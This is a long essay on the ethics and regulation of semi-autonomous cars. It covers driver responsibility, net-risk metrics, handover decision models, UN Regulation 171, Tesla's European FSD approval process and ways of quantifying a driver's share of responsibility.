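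*Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* (2022) opposes a ban on human driving. It relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may forbid only what harms others, and takes harm to mean violating someone's rights. People constantly impose small, needless risks on each other, for example by jogging on the pavement instead of a treadmill, so only a significant needless risk can violate anyone's rights. Someone who goes for a drive purely for fun, when they could have stayed at home, exposes others to the full risk of driving by hand. Someone who drives to work by hand, when the car could have done it, adds only the amount by which that risk exceeds the self-driving car's. If the pleasure trip violates nobody's rights, driving to work by hand doesn't either.

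The subtraction is correct, but the argument leaves out what people get in return for the risk. Someone who drives for pleasure gets a drive they couldn't have had at home, but a commuter reaches the same office whether they or the car does the driving. Risks that are trivial for one driver also add up across many. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a person driving 12,000 miles a year would be involved in about one death every 7,600 years. Halving that rate would hardly matter to any one driver, but it would save about 6,500 lives a year across 100 million such drivers. The argument therefore works better against a legal ban than as a reason to drive by hand, and the paper accepts that people may have a moral duty to use the safer car.

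### Safer than whom?

A driver can rely on measured performance and still act on facts that only the driver has. Acting on such facts is a broken-leg exception of the kind Meehl allowed, and the driver's aim is still to hurt as few people as possible.

A comparison with the average driver may also not hold for a particular driver. Sparrow and Howard point out that a small minority of drivers, often young or reckless, cause most road deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. If 80% of drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles and the other 20% have 3.0, the average is 1.0. A system with 0.8 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver, but would crash 60% more often than the careful majority.

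If a careful driver switches on that system, their passenger's risk also rises by 60%, and the passenger may not know the driver had a choice. According to Sparrow and Howard, consequentialists, who judge policies by their overall results, would introduce such a car as soon as it was safer than the average driver. Kantians, who object to sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, might wait until it was safer than most drivers or even the best one, because well-informed careful drivers wouldn't agree to ride in it before then. Sparrow and Howard think governments should reason like consequentialists, and expect the technology to meet the stricter standard quickly anyway.

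When drivers can choose, much of this disagreement disappears. If everyone uses the system, the crash rate falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If only the dangerous 20% use it, the rate falls to 0.56, and no careful driver or passenger is worse off. Each driver should therefore compare the system with themselves rather than with the average driver.

The dangerous drivers may all think they are careful, in which case nobody uses the system and the rate stays at 1.0. Drivers who have only their own opinion of their driving should therefore give the average a lot of weight. A history of insurance claims or near misses is better evidence than that opinion.

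Consent can still matter when the performance figures are close. If a nervous passenger asks a rested driver to switch the system off, and the driver is about as safe without it, the driver should probably agree. If the driver is exhausted, the passenger's preference is a much weaker reason to switch it off, because the people outside the car haven't consented to the extra risk.

### When fewer people die but more pedestrians do

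Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that automated cars should reduce net risk, meaning total harm compared with human driving, but that this is not enough to make them acceptable.

Some of their objections are about measuring the wrong thing. One is what they call a risk subsidy, where the benefit of emergency braking hides harm done by the automation. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although their cars still did much better than the average American vehicle.

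They also warn that thousands of cars with the same software can fail in the same way at once, for example after a faulty update. A good record is therefore weaker evidence about the next version of the software than it would be if cars failed independently.

Other objections would remain even if the figures were perfect. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. To see what different views imply, suppose both changes happen in a country where 9,000 people a year die in crashes.

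| Who dies | Everyone drives by hand | Everyone uses the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car itself | 5,000 | 4,050 | −950 |
| People in other cars | 2,000 | 1,950 | −50 |
| Pedestrians | 2,000 | 2,100 | +100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 8,100 | −900 |

Someone who cares only about total harm will recommend the system, since it saves 900 lives. That is an improvement of exactly 10%, which a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves popularised as sufficient reason to introduce automated cars.

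Sparrow and Howard would probably let people buy the system, because it reduces total deaths. But their case against human driving depends on the risk to third parties, and the system raises deaths among pedestrians and people in other cars from 4,000 to 4,050. By their argument, driving by hand would therefore not be wrong, even though it leads to 900 more deaths overall.

In this example, the risk to pedestrians rises by 5%, and Koopman and Widen would want the manufacturer to fix that first. They cite a 2020 European Commission report, which recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm than before, even if total harm falls.

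The obvious objection to waiting for the repair is that, if it takes two years, 1,800 more people will die than if everyone had used the system immediately. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people the system would have saved. Koopman and Widen's answer is partly practical. They expect the public to turn against cars that keep killing people in ways the maker could have prevented at reasonable cost, and a loss of trust could delay the benefits for everyone. They may be right, but a prediction about public opinion doesn't show that pedestrians' deaths should count for more.

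A better argument is that people in the car chose to travel in it and benefit from its safety, while the pedestrians neither chose the trip nor benefit from it. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes in a car, and may gain overall, but those who rarely travel by car bear the extra risk and get little in return.

Individual drivers can often avoid the dilemma by using the system only on some roads. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 occupants' lives are saved on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians, and that all the extra pedestrian deaths happen in towns. If drivers use the system on motorways and steer by hand in towns, total deaths fall to 8,200 and no more pedestrians die than before. Most of the apparent conflict came from combining the figures for motorways and towns, although drivers can decide separately whether to use the system in each.

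The reasons still conflict in the towns, where the system would save 200 people in cars but kill 100 more pedestrians. Driving by hand there seems reasonable, since it doesn't shift danger onto people who get nothing from the system. But it would lead to 100 more deaths in total, so a driver who cares only about the total should leave the system on.

A related question is whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, a distinction Woollard raises in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* The distinction may matter in a single emergency. Koopman and Widen describe a design in which a car about to hit a tree may not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several occupants. The distinction helps less in deciding whether to switch the system on, because the driver endangers other people either way.

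### Negligence

Koopman and Widen argue that a computer driver should meet the same standard of care as a person. In one of their examples, an automated car runs a red light and kills someone on a marked crossing. A person who did this would very probably be negligent, and Koopman and Widen don't think the car's low overall death rate should excuse it.

Good conduct and good results usually favour the same choice. The system has a better overall record than a human driver, but the best option is normally the same system without the dangerous behaviour. When Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 because their software let them roll through stop signs, it didn't have to abandon automated driving. Koopman and Widen note that regulators also tend to look at particular dangers. American regulators ask whether a risk is unreasonable, and British ones ask whether the maker has reduced it as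 far as is reasonably practicable.

A supervising driver can apply the same principle immediately. If the car is about to run a red light, they can brake and still let it drive the rest of the way. The system's average record isn't a reason against braking, because it includes everything the car does well, while the driver is correcting one mistake.

However, a car that is never to blame isn't necessarily safe. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, yet more people get hurt. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated cars to do better than human drivers both in crashes they cause and in crashes overall.

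### The cyclist and the double yellow line

Traffic law can conflict with what seems sensible at the time. Koopman and Widen think that automated cars should obey it and that makers who find a rule too strict should lobby to change it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues found that experts in automated driving are often more flexible (*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, 2025).

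They interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, and first asked what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. They then showed a video in which an automated car is taking someone to an important meeting. It catches up with a cyclist going half as fast, on a road with a double yellow line, which cars may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe place to overtake in sight.

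Several experts said the car should cross the line because staying behind could hold up traffic, annoy the people in the car and make the cyclist nervous. Only one, who was also the only expert with a legal background, said it should stay behind. Five expected the driver to take over and overtake, and three of these mentioned the need to save time. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that obeying the law should be the default, with limited exceptions when breaking a rule is fully safe and serves something more important.

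The study shows which reasons experts think of, but it can't establish who is right. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and mainly asked what would happen in the video rather than what should happen. Some participants also seem to have assumed that an empty lane is a safe one.

Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the cyclist 25. If the car has to gain 20 metres to get past, overtaking takes about three seconds. The car covers 40 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the driver needs a clear view of at least 80 metres. The road authority may have painted the line because drivers there can't see that far. Following the cyclist for a kilometre would delay the car by 72 seconds.

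Traffic law is therefore partly a source of information about danger, and a driver who obeys it often reduces harm in ways they can't see. Drivers also have a separate reason to obey it, because other people rely on them to do so. A driver may be right to cross the line if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the road ahead is clearly visible. Being late for a meeting is the kind of excuse that makes people suspicious of exceptions, and it doesn't justify overriding a car that is waiting behind a cyclist.

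### Someone to answer for it

Even if a machine hurts fewer people, it may matter that a person can answer for what it does. Philosophers and engineers discuss this as meaningful human control, an idea that comes from debates about automated weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish to leave a cyclist plenty of room. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person.

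*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested whether drivers' behaviour reveals how much control they feel they have. Its 24 participants, mostly students and researchers, drove a simulator with two kinds of automated steering. In one, driver and car both applied force to the wheel at the same time. In the other, the car gave up the steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take it back about a second after they eased off. After each drive, participants rated how much control they had and how responsible they felt, among other things.

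The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and what drivers did, but confirmed only one. The more a driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, though the car always tried to follow a fixed path and couldn't adapt to anyone. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the car's failures felt more in control. The sample was small enough to miss real effects, but a driver shouldn't treat a feeling of control as proof that they could stop the car in time.

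Participants reacted faster with shared steering and tended to feel more in control. Yet they felt about equally responsible with both systems, apparently because the researchers had told them they were responsible, though being told this did not make them more able to prevent a crash.

Having someone answerable for a crash has value apart from safety, because an injured person may want an explanation and an apology as well as compensation. It can also improve performance, since a maker that has to answer for a crash has more reason to prevent the next one. But the driver doesn't have to steer for someone to be answerable. In *Driving with the Machine* (2022), Story describes riding in a Tesla with a former student he calls Charlie, and argues that Charlie is responsible for the drive even though he doesn't fully control it.

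A Level 2 driver is responsible whether they defer to the car or override it, so that responsibility gives them no reason to take over from a car that is driving well. It does give them a reason not to switch the system on when they are too tired or distracted to supervise it, because they would be responsible for a car they had little chance of correcting.

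## Should the driver, the car or a fixed rule make the choice?

A driver who is too tired to supervise the car may also be too tired to realise this, so it can help if the driver doesn't have to make every choice. The manufacturer can set in advance where the system can be used. Software can monitor the driver and the road and choose whether the driver or the car is in control, and emergency functions can act without the driver's approval. Many new cars already combine several of these methods with the driver's discretion.

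### Leaving it to the driver

Letting drivers choose allows them to use what only they know, such as that they slept badly or that the road ahead floods after rain. But it does nothing to correct their misjudgements, including those about themselves.

Halin and colleagues tested how people use this freedom. In a simulator, 29 participants drove the same route through a small town and along a highway six times, and could switch adaptive cruise control on or off as they liked. Traffic ranged from light to heavy with roadworks, and on half the drives a voice asked them to add numbers such as 83 and 42. They used cruise control less in the more complex conditions, but the mental arithmetic made no significant difference.

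These drivers seem to have adjusted to the road but not to their own distraction. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect. It is also unclear which way a distracted driver should adjust, since cruise control helped participants keep a steadier position in their lane. But if drivers don't account for their own distraction, there is a case for having the car or a fixed rule do so.

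### Limits fixed in advance

A fixed limit stops a driver from switching the system on in the wrong place out of habit. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says that BMW's and Ford's European approvals for hands-free driving cover only motorways.

The drawback of a fixed limit is that it treats all roads and drivers on the same side of it alike. It keeps the system off on a quiet main road where an exhausted driver might be safer with it, and allows it on a motorway where the same driver can't supervise it. Limits also require a handover wherever the car crosses one. Carmakers can relax them as a system improves, as Mercedes did when it raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h.

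The car also can't enforce some limits, because it can't detect that it has crossed them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for Level 2 systems, requires the maker to list such limits and to satisfy the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. The driver then has to know the limits and apply them, which again relies on the driver's discretion.

### A car that chooses who drives

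Ríos Insua and colleagues worked out how a car could choose between driving itself, handing over to the driver and making an emergency stop. Their model is for Level 3 and 4 cars that can ask the driver to take over. It repeatedly forecasts the next few seconds, for example in ten half-second steps. The forecasts cover whether the car will stay within its operating conditions, what will be in its way, and whether the driver will be paying attention.

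The system infers attention from signs such as blinking and head position because it can't observe it directly. In the simulation that accompanies the model, an attentive driver on a clear road has a 15% chance of becoming distracted in the next step. A high blink count is seven times as likely from a distracted driver as from an attentive one. By Bayes' rule, one such count raises the probability of distraction from 15% to 55%, and a second in a row to 91%.

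The system then calculates the expected utility of each driving mode, d:

ψ(d) = ∫∫ u(d, z, Y, θ, g) p(Y, θ | D) dY dθ

Here u is the score for how well things would go, z is the planned path, Y is the objects and traffic ahead, θ is the driver's state, g is the latest operating conditions, and D is all the data so far. The formula averages the score over every combination of traffic and driver state, weighting each combination by its probability. The score can include safety, comfort, fuel and travel time.

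Suppose the car is approaching a flooded stretch of road. The expected utility is −3 if the car keeps driving itself, 0.5 if an attentive driver takes over and −8 if a distracted one does. If the probability of distraction is π, handing over has an expected utility of 0.5 − 8.5π, which exceeds −3 only when π is below 41%. The car should therefore not hand over to the driver who blinked a lot once, whose probability of distraction is 55%, even though that driver would handle the flood better than the car if attentive. These utilities are invented, but they show how the decision in the model depends on the driver's state.

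In the full procedure, the system gives a standard warning when it is fairly likely to leave its operating conditions, and a critical one when this is very likely. Other warnings respond to an inattentive driver or to sudden changes that were improbable according to the forecasts. Once the risk is critical, the system compares the expected utility of each mode. If the driver's is higher, it asks them to take over. If its own is higher, it makes an emergency stop, because it is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

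Below the critical level, the system keeps driving even if the driver would do better, so the model doesn't always put the better driver in control. The maker's fixed limits still determine when the model compares the two.

After each takeover, the system compares the driver's performance with its forecast and updates the probability that the driver will fall short of the forecast next time. If it starts by treating all values of this probability as equally likely, and the driver falls short in three takeovers out of four, the updated probability is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The system can then advise more training, or weigh risks more cautiously when deciding whether to hand over to this driver again.

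### What the simulation found

Ríos Insua and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated single-lane road divided into cells, with rocks and puddles as the hazards. Hitting a rock scored −100 and skidding −10, while speed and time spent in automatic mode earned small rewards. No real people took part. The simulated car and driver differed in what they could perceive and how quickly they responded:

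| Who is driving | Sees a rock from | Sees a puddle from | Time to respond to a takeover request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 cells away | 1 cell away | Not applicable |
| Attentive driver | 5 cells away | 5 cells away | 1 step |
| Distracted driver | 2 cells away | Never | 3 steps |

When a hazard seemed likely and the driver had the higher expected utility, the car handed control to the driver unless the probability of distraction was above 90%. If that probability was between 50% and 90%, the car also gave a warning. It took control back when the probability passed 75%, or after ten cells.

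In 1,000 simulated trips, the car drove itself most of the time, but most trips included a skid or a crash. Every crash happened while a distracted driver had control. In another experiment, a handover became an option only at a higher probability of danger, and the system took control back once distraction was 50% likely. That experiment had far fewer crashes and skids.

Ríos Insua and colleagues attribute the crashes to human error rather than the automation. This is only partly fair, because the system had handed control to those distracted drivers. The simulated car could hardly have hit a rock, because it was set up to always detect them in time to stop. The results therefore can't show that cars drive better than distracted people. But they do show that a system can do harm by handing over at the wrong moment, even if it correctly predicts trouble.

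Such a system removes the need for drivers to judge their own alertness, but it can misread them. A camera might mistake a squint in low sun for drowsiness, or fail to detect that a driver whose eyes are open is daydreaming. A misreading usually does little harm if the system's only response is to keep driving or stop gently, but it is much more dangerous if the system hands control to a driver who isn't ready.

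### Learning when to hand over

The model's utilities and thresholds have to come from its designers. Research on "learning to defer" instead trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly*, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave it a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. During training, the system pays for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps, and for the person's mistakes, plus a charge for their time, on the cases it passes on. In the simplest version, it should pass on a case x when:

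P(person is right | x) − charge > P(system is right | x)

This differs from handing over whenever the system is unsure. If the system identifies obstacles in fog correctly 80% of the time and the driver only 60%, the system should make the decision. On a clear day, the system might be right 99% of the time and the driver 99.9%, so the system should hand over if the penalty for doing so is small enough, even though it is much more confident than in the fog.

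Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on classifying images and text, where the person can take their time. Driving is harder because each handover changes what happens next. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to sequences of decisions. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, its algorithm learned when to switch between human and machine control more efficiently than general-purpose methods that ignored the structure of the problem. The human drivers were simulated too, so the result doesn't show how owners would cope with the switches.

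Training data is hard to get for real cars. The system needs data on how well this driver would handle situations that the car normally handles itself, and ordinary driving seldom provides it. A system trained on paid, alert test drivers would also overestimate how well a tired owner would drive. A takeover takes a few seconds too, and the situation may change in that time. These methods therefore seem better suited to identifying the kinds of road where the system needs help, so that the car can warn the driver early, than to handing over a decision in the last two seconds.

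### Acting without asking

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, and by then there is little to weigh up. Regulation 171 defines the risk of a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 15 metres ahead and nobody has braked, the evidence of a mistake is overwhelming, and the case for braking hard is well above the override threshold.

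Automatic emergency braking prevents up to half of all rear-end crashes, according to IIHS research cited by the institute's president in the insurance news site Carrier Management in 2024. But the quality of these systems varies. Only one of the first ten small SUVs earned the top rating in a tougher test that IIHS introduced that year.

These functions make up for drivers who react late or not at all, but they sometimes brake needlessly, which can cause a rear-end collision. They also can't help with decisions that have to be made earlier, such as how closely to follow another car on ice.

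### The Überlingen rule

Aviation regulators have gone further and tell pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, even when an air traffic controller tells them otherwise. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, and the cargo plane's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on the two planes died.

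Investigators found that the rules at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, clarified them in 2003. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who knows that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change the plane's path until the conflict is over. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre itself.

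Such a strict rule works mainly because the two planes' systems coordinate, so that one plane climbs while the other descends. If one crew obeys and the other improvises, the result can be worse than if both had ignored the system. On an ordinary street, cyclists, pedestrians and older cars don't exchange messages with a semi-autonomous car, so a driver who overrides it isn't disrupting a manoeuvre coordinated with them.

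TCAS also has a simple task. It instructs pilots to change height, usually where there is free space above and below, and a needless manoeuvre typically changes the aircraft's height by only a few hundred feet. A needless swerve, however, can put a car into oncoming traffic. Pilots practise their response in simulators, while many car owners have never experienced their car's emergency manoeuvres.

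The controller at Überlingen didn't know what TCAS had instructed, and his radar picture was less up to date than the onboard system's. But a driver sees the same road as the car's cameras and may understand it better. The driver's position also differs from the controller's because ICAO's rule covers which of two outside instructions a pilot should follow, and the pilot can still refuse a dangerous one.

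Emergency braking comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it is simple and brief and usually does little harm when it isn't needed. Drivers could reasonably adopt a rule of not cancelling it with the accelerator unless they can see that the road is clear. If they followed a similar rule for everything FSD does, from choosing lanes to turning across traffic, they would allow the mistakes they are supposed to prevent.

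### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Regulation 171 leaves the final choice to the driver. Only a deliberate action by the driver may switch on the assistance system, so a car that took back control by itself, as in Ríos Insua and colleagues' simulation, wouldn't comply. The driver must be able to switch the system off or override it at any time, and overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift five kilograms. The car must also have emergency braking, which the assistance system may not suppress.

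The original 2024 version requires the system to monitor both hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel within five seconds of letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. If the driver looks away, the system must prompt them to look back within five seconds, and give a stronger prompt with sound or vibration within another three. If they still don't respond, it must instruct them to take control and begin a safe stop no later than about 18 seconds after they looked away. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car.

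This is much stricter than the 35 seconds that IIHS allows before a car must start slowing. In its 2024 ratings, the best system, Lexus Teammate, gave alerts after four seconds and began slowing after 16. Another Lexus system and two from Genesis took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored the alerts. Only GM's system met every requirement for emergencies, but like the other 13, it failed at least one test of driver monitoring. BMW's did not react when engineers covered the driver's face or the camera.

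Later amendments let the system do more by itself. The first set provided for manoeuvres that the system starts itself and for skipping requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). It took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that UN members adopted a second set in June 2026. These rules allow a car to overtake without asking the driver, who may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

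ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, opposes the change because more capable systems make drivers less attentive. Even the original regulation states that monitoring can't directly detect a wandering mind. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative also had reservations, fearing that driver assistance would come too close to automated driving. IIHS takes nearly the opposite approach to the new rules and wants drivers to start or confirm every lane change, so that they stay involved in the decisions they are supposed to supervise.

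### Tesla's exemptions

Tesla wanted more freedom than even the first amendments allowed, so it applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets a country approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. Tesla argues that its neural network is incompatible with fixed, deterministic rules because it learns from examples of good human driving and chooses paths by weighing probabilities.

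It asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself, on highways and on other roads, without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as the camera can monitor the driver. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even when it has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already warning them. The last two would let the car corner more sharply and exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

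Starting a manoeuvre with an inattentive driver is the hardest of these to justify, because the car would be relying on supervision that its monitoring suggests is missing. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example when a lane is about to end. Tesla reports that the car had given an attention warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America, though that is still about 13 million. Tesla also reports far fewer minor collisions during lane changes on FSD than during those by hand, but this average comes mostly from drivers who had received no warning, so the exemption needs separate evidence about lane changes that follow one.

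Tesla's argument about speed has a similar weakness. The company examined 708 European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. Keeping pace may make sense on a motorway, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian on a street where everyone is speeding. A Brussels pedestrians' group found that FSD exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*.

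### Where approvals stand

RDW approved the system for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after an assessment that took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 of its own test runs. RDW says it also independently checked how Tesla had collected its data. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately. The European software differs from the American version, so experience with one is only a rough guide to the other.

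By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW doesn't explain which incidents count as relevant. At the European rate for manually driven Teslas, there would be about 18 collisions over that distance, most of them minor. Either the system had far fewer collisions than that, or RDW didn't count some of them as relevant. RDW first called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but later only "at least as safe". For now, it requires Tesla to report every month instead of once a year.

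Eleven other EU countries have since recognised the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the population. The 12 countries that allow the system represent only 28.6% of the population, but Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany has said it supports EU approval. France, which had objected to speeding and weak driver monitoring, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

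By then, Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring and reduced how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car to go. If all 14 countries vote yes on 15 December, Tesla will still need at least one more country, with 2.6% of the EU's population, or several smaller ones. The 12 countries that allow the system at home don't have to vote for EU approval, and the committee could still postpone the vote. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals that depend on it will end too, according to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*.

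## How much of a shared failure is the driver's doing?

The driver of a Level 2 car can always override it, so after almost any crash someone can argue that the driver should have prevented it. The car has often made a mistake too. How much the driver contributed to the crash can differ from how much other people blame them. Courts have their own rules for dividing fault, but judgements about both can influence their decisions.

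### Measuring the driver's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to calculate the driver's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from how well an observer could predict the outcome by knowing only what the system did. Whatever the observer still can't predict must come from the person, and this is the person's share of responsibility. If the system recommends an action and the person has the final decision, the share is:

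H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's recommendation. H(X) is the entropy of X, the standard measure of how uncertain an observer is about the action before knowing the recommendation. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation.

Suppose a car plans to go at half the junctions it reaches and wait at the other half. The driver overrides one plan in ten, equally often in each direction. An observer who doesn't know the plan has one bit of uncertainty about whether the car will go. Knowing the plan reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the driver's share is 47%. If the driver overrides one plan in 100, their share is 8%, and if they never override, it is zero. On the same assumptions, Tesla's test drivers in Europe, who intervened at about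 one traffic light in 40, would have a share of 17%.

These percentages measure how far a driver acts independently of the system, not whether the driver helped. A driver who changes a tenth of the decisions gets almost half the responsibility, because even rare departures from the car's plan add a lot of entropy. An override that saves a cyclist counts the same as one that gets the driver home sooner. A driver who did the opposite of every plan would have a share of zero, because the plan would perfectly predict their actions.

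Douer and Meyer also calculated the share for an ideally rational person who has some information of their own. Their example was a weapon that identifies targets, but the reasoning applies to any system that sorts hazards from harmless objects. The person's share falls as the system gets better than they are at telling the two apart. It is below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If both are equally good, the person's share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor system adds little information.

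In this model, it makes no difference whether the person must approve each action or just has the chance to stop it. Deferring by doing nothing therefore counts as a decision, as it does for a Level 2 driver. But Douer and Meyer warn that giving someone the final decision doesn't guarantee them much influence on the result.

### What people contributed in the laboratory

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the calculated share with what people did and how they felt about it. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. Half the students got rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half got easier ones. Everyone worked with both a poor system, right 69% of the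 time, and a good one, right 87% of the time.

After each system, participants answered three questions about how much they had contributed themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's own ability | System | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
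| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculation predicted the order correctly and was usually close. It was less accurate for people with poor ability and a good system, who should have left nearly everything to the system but kept overruling it. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Their larger share of responsibility therefore reflected bad decisions, and a driver could increase their own share in the same way by overruling a car that judges better than they do.

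In a second experiment, 30 students with poor ability used two equally sensitive systems. One gave the risks the same weight as the students did. The other was far more cautious, flagging 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones. The students' calculated share rose from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second, and their observed share rose from 43% to 85%. A car that often braked for harmless things such as shadows would similarly leave more of the decision to its driver, even if it detected hazards much better than the driver did.

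The students' sense of how much they had contributed followed what they had done fairly closely, although it depended most on how good they thought the system was. Drivers may judge their own contribution less accurately, because the students learned after every item whether they had been right, while a driver who overrides the car almost never finds out.

### One crash instead of an average

An average over many decisions can't show what a driver contributed to one crash. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two further measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*: the person's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the decision was at the time.

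Their numerical example concerns a general warning system, but it could apply to a car that begins to brake for an obstacle. Based on the system's past accuracy alone, the chance that the obstacle is real is 72%. Based on what the driver sees alone, it is 1%. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives 8%. The driver presses the accelerator to cancel the braking, and the obstacle turns out to be real.

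To find the driver's share of the information, Douer and Meyer measure how far the combined estimate lies from each of the separate ones:

distance from the system's estimate / (distance from the system's estimate + distance from the person's estimate)

The calculation uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The combined estimate of 8% is much closer to what the driver saw (a distance of 0.16) than to the system's warning (0.58), so the driver's share is 79%.

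Whether the driver acted reasonably depends on the stakes. Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to reacting to a false alarm and −20 to missing a real danger. Rejecting the warning then has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4, so rejecting it was entirely reasonable, even though the danger is real 8% of the time.

Those stakes are much too low for a car. If hitting the obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking gently for nothing, as in the earlier override threshold example, the driver should let the car brake whenever the chance of an obstacle is above about 1%. The chance here was 8%, so pressing the accelerator was a serious mistake. The driver's share of the information is 79% with either set of stakes, so it can't show whether they were at fault.

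The second measure has a technical weakness too. Douer and Meyer rate a decision's reasonableness as e^(U − U*), where U is its expected value and U* is that of the best option. In their example, accepting the warning scores practically zero. Dividing all the points by ten would raise the score to 20% without changing the choice itself. An expert witness could therefore make a bad decision look better or worse just by choosing the units.

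### Whom the public blames

People who hear about a crash judge it without calculating how much the driver contributed. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six colleagues, 2020) reports five studies of how they judge. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second one who can step in, and either can be a person or a machine.

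There were two kinds of failure. In a missed intervention, the main driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. Someone supervising a Level 2 car would do the same by deferring to the car's wrong decision. In a bad intervention, the main driver is right to stay on course, but the second driver takes over and steers into the pedestrian, as a supervisor would by overriding the car's correct decision.

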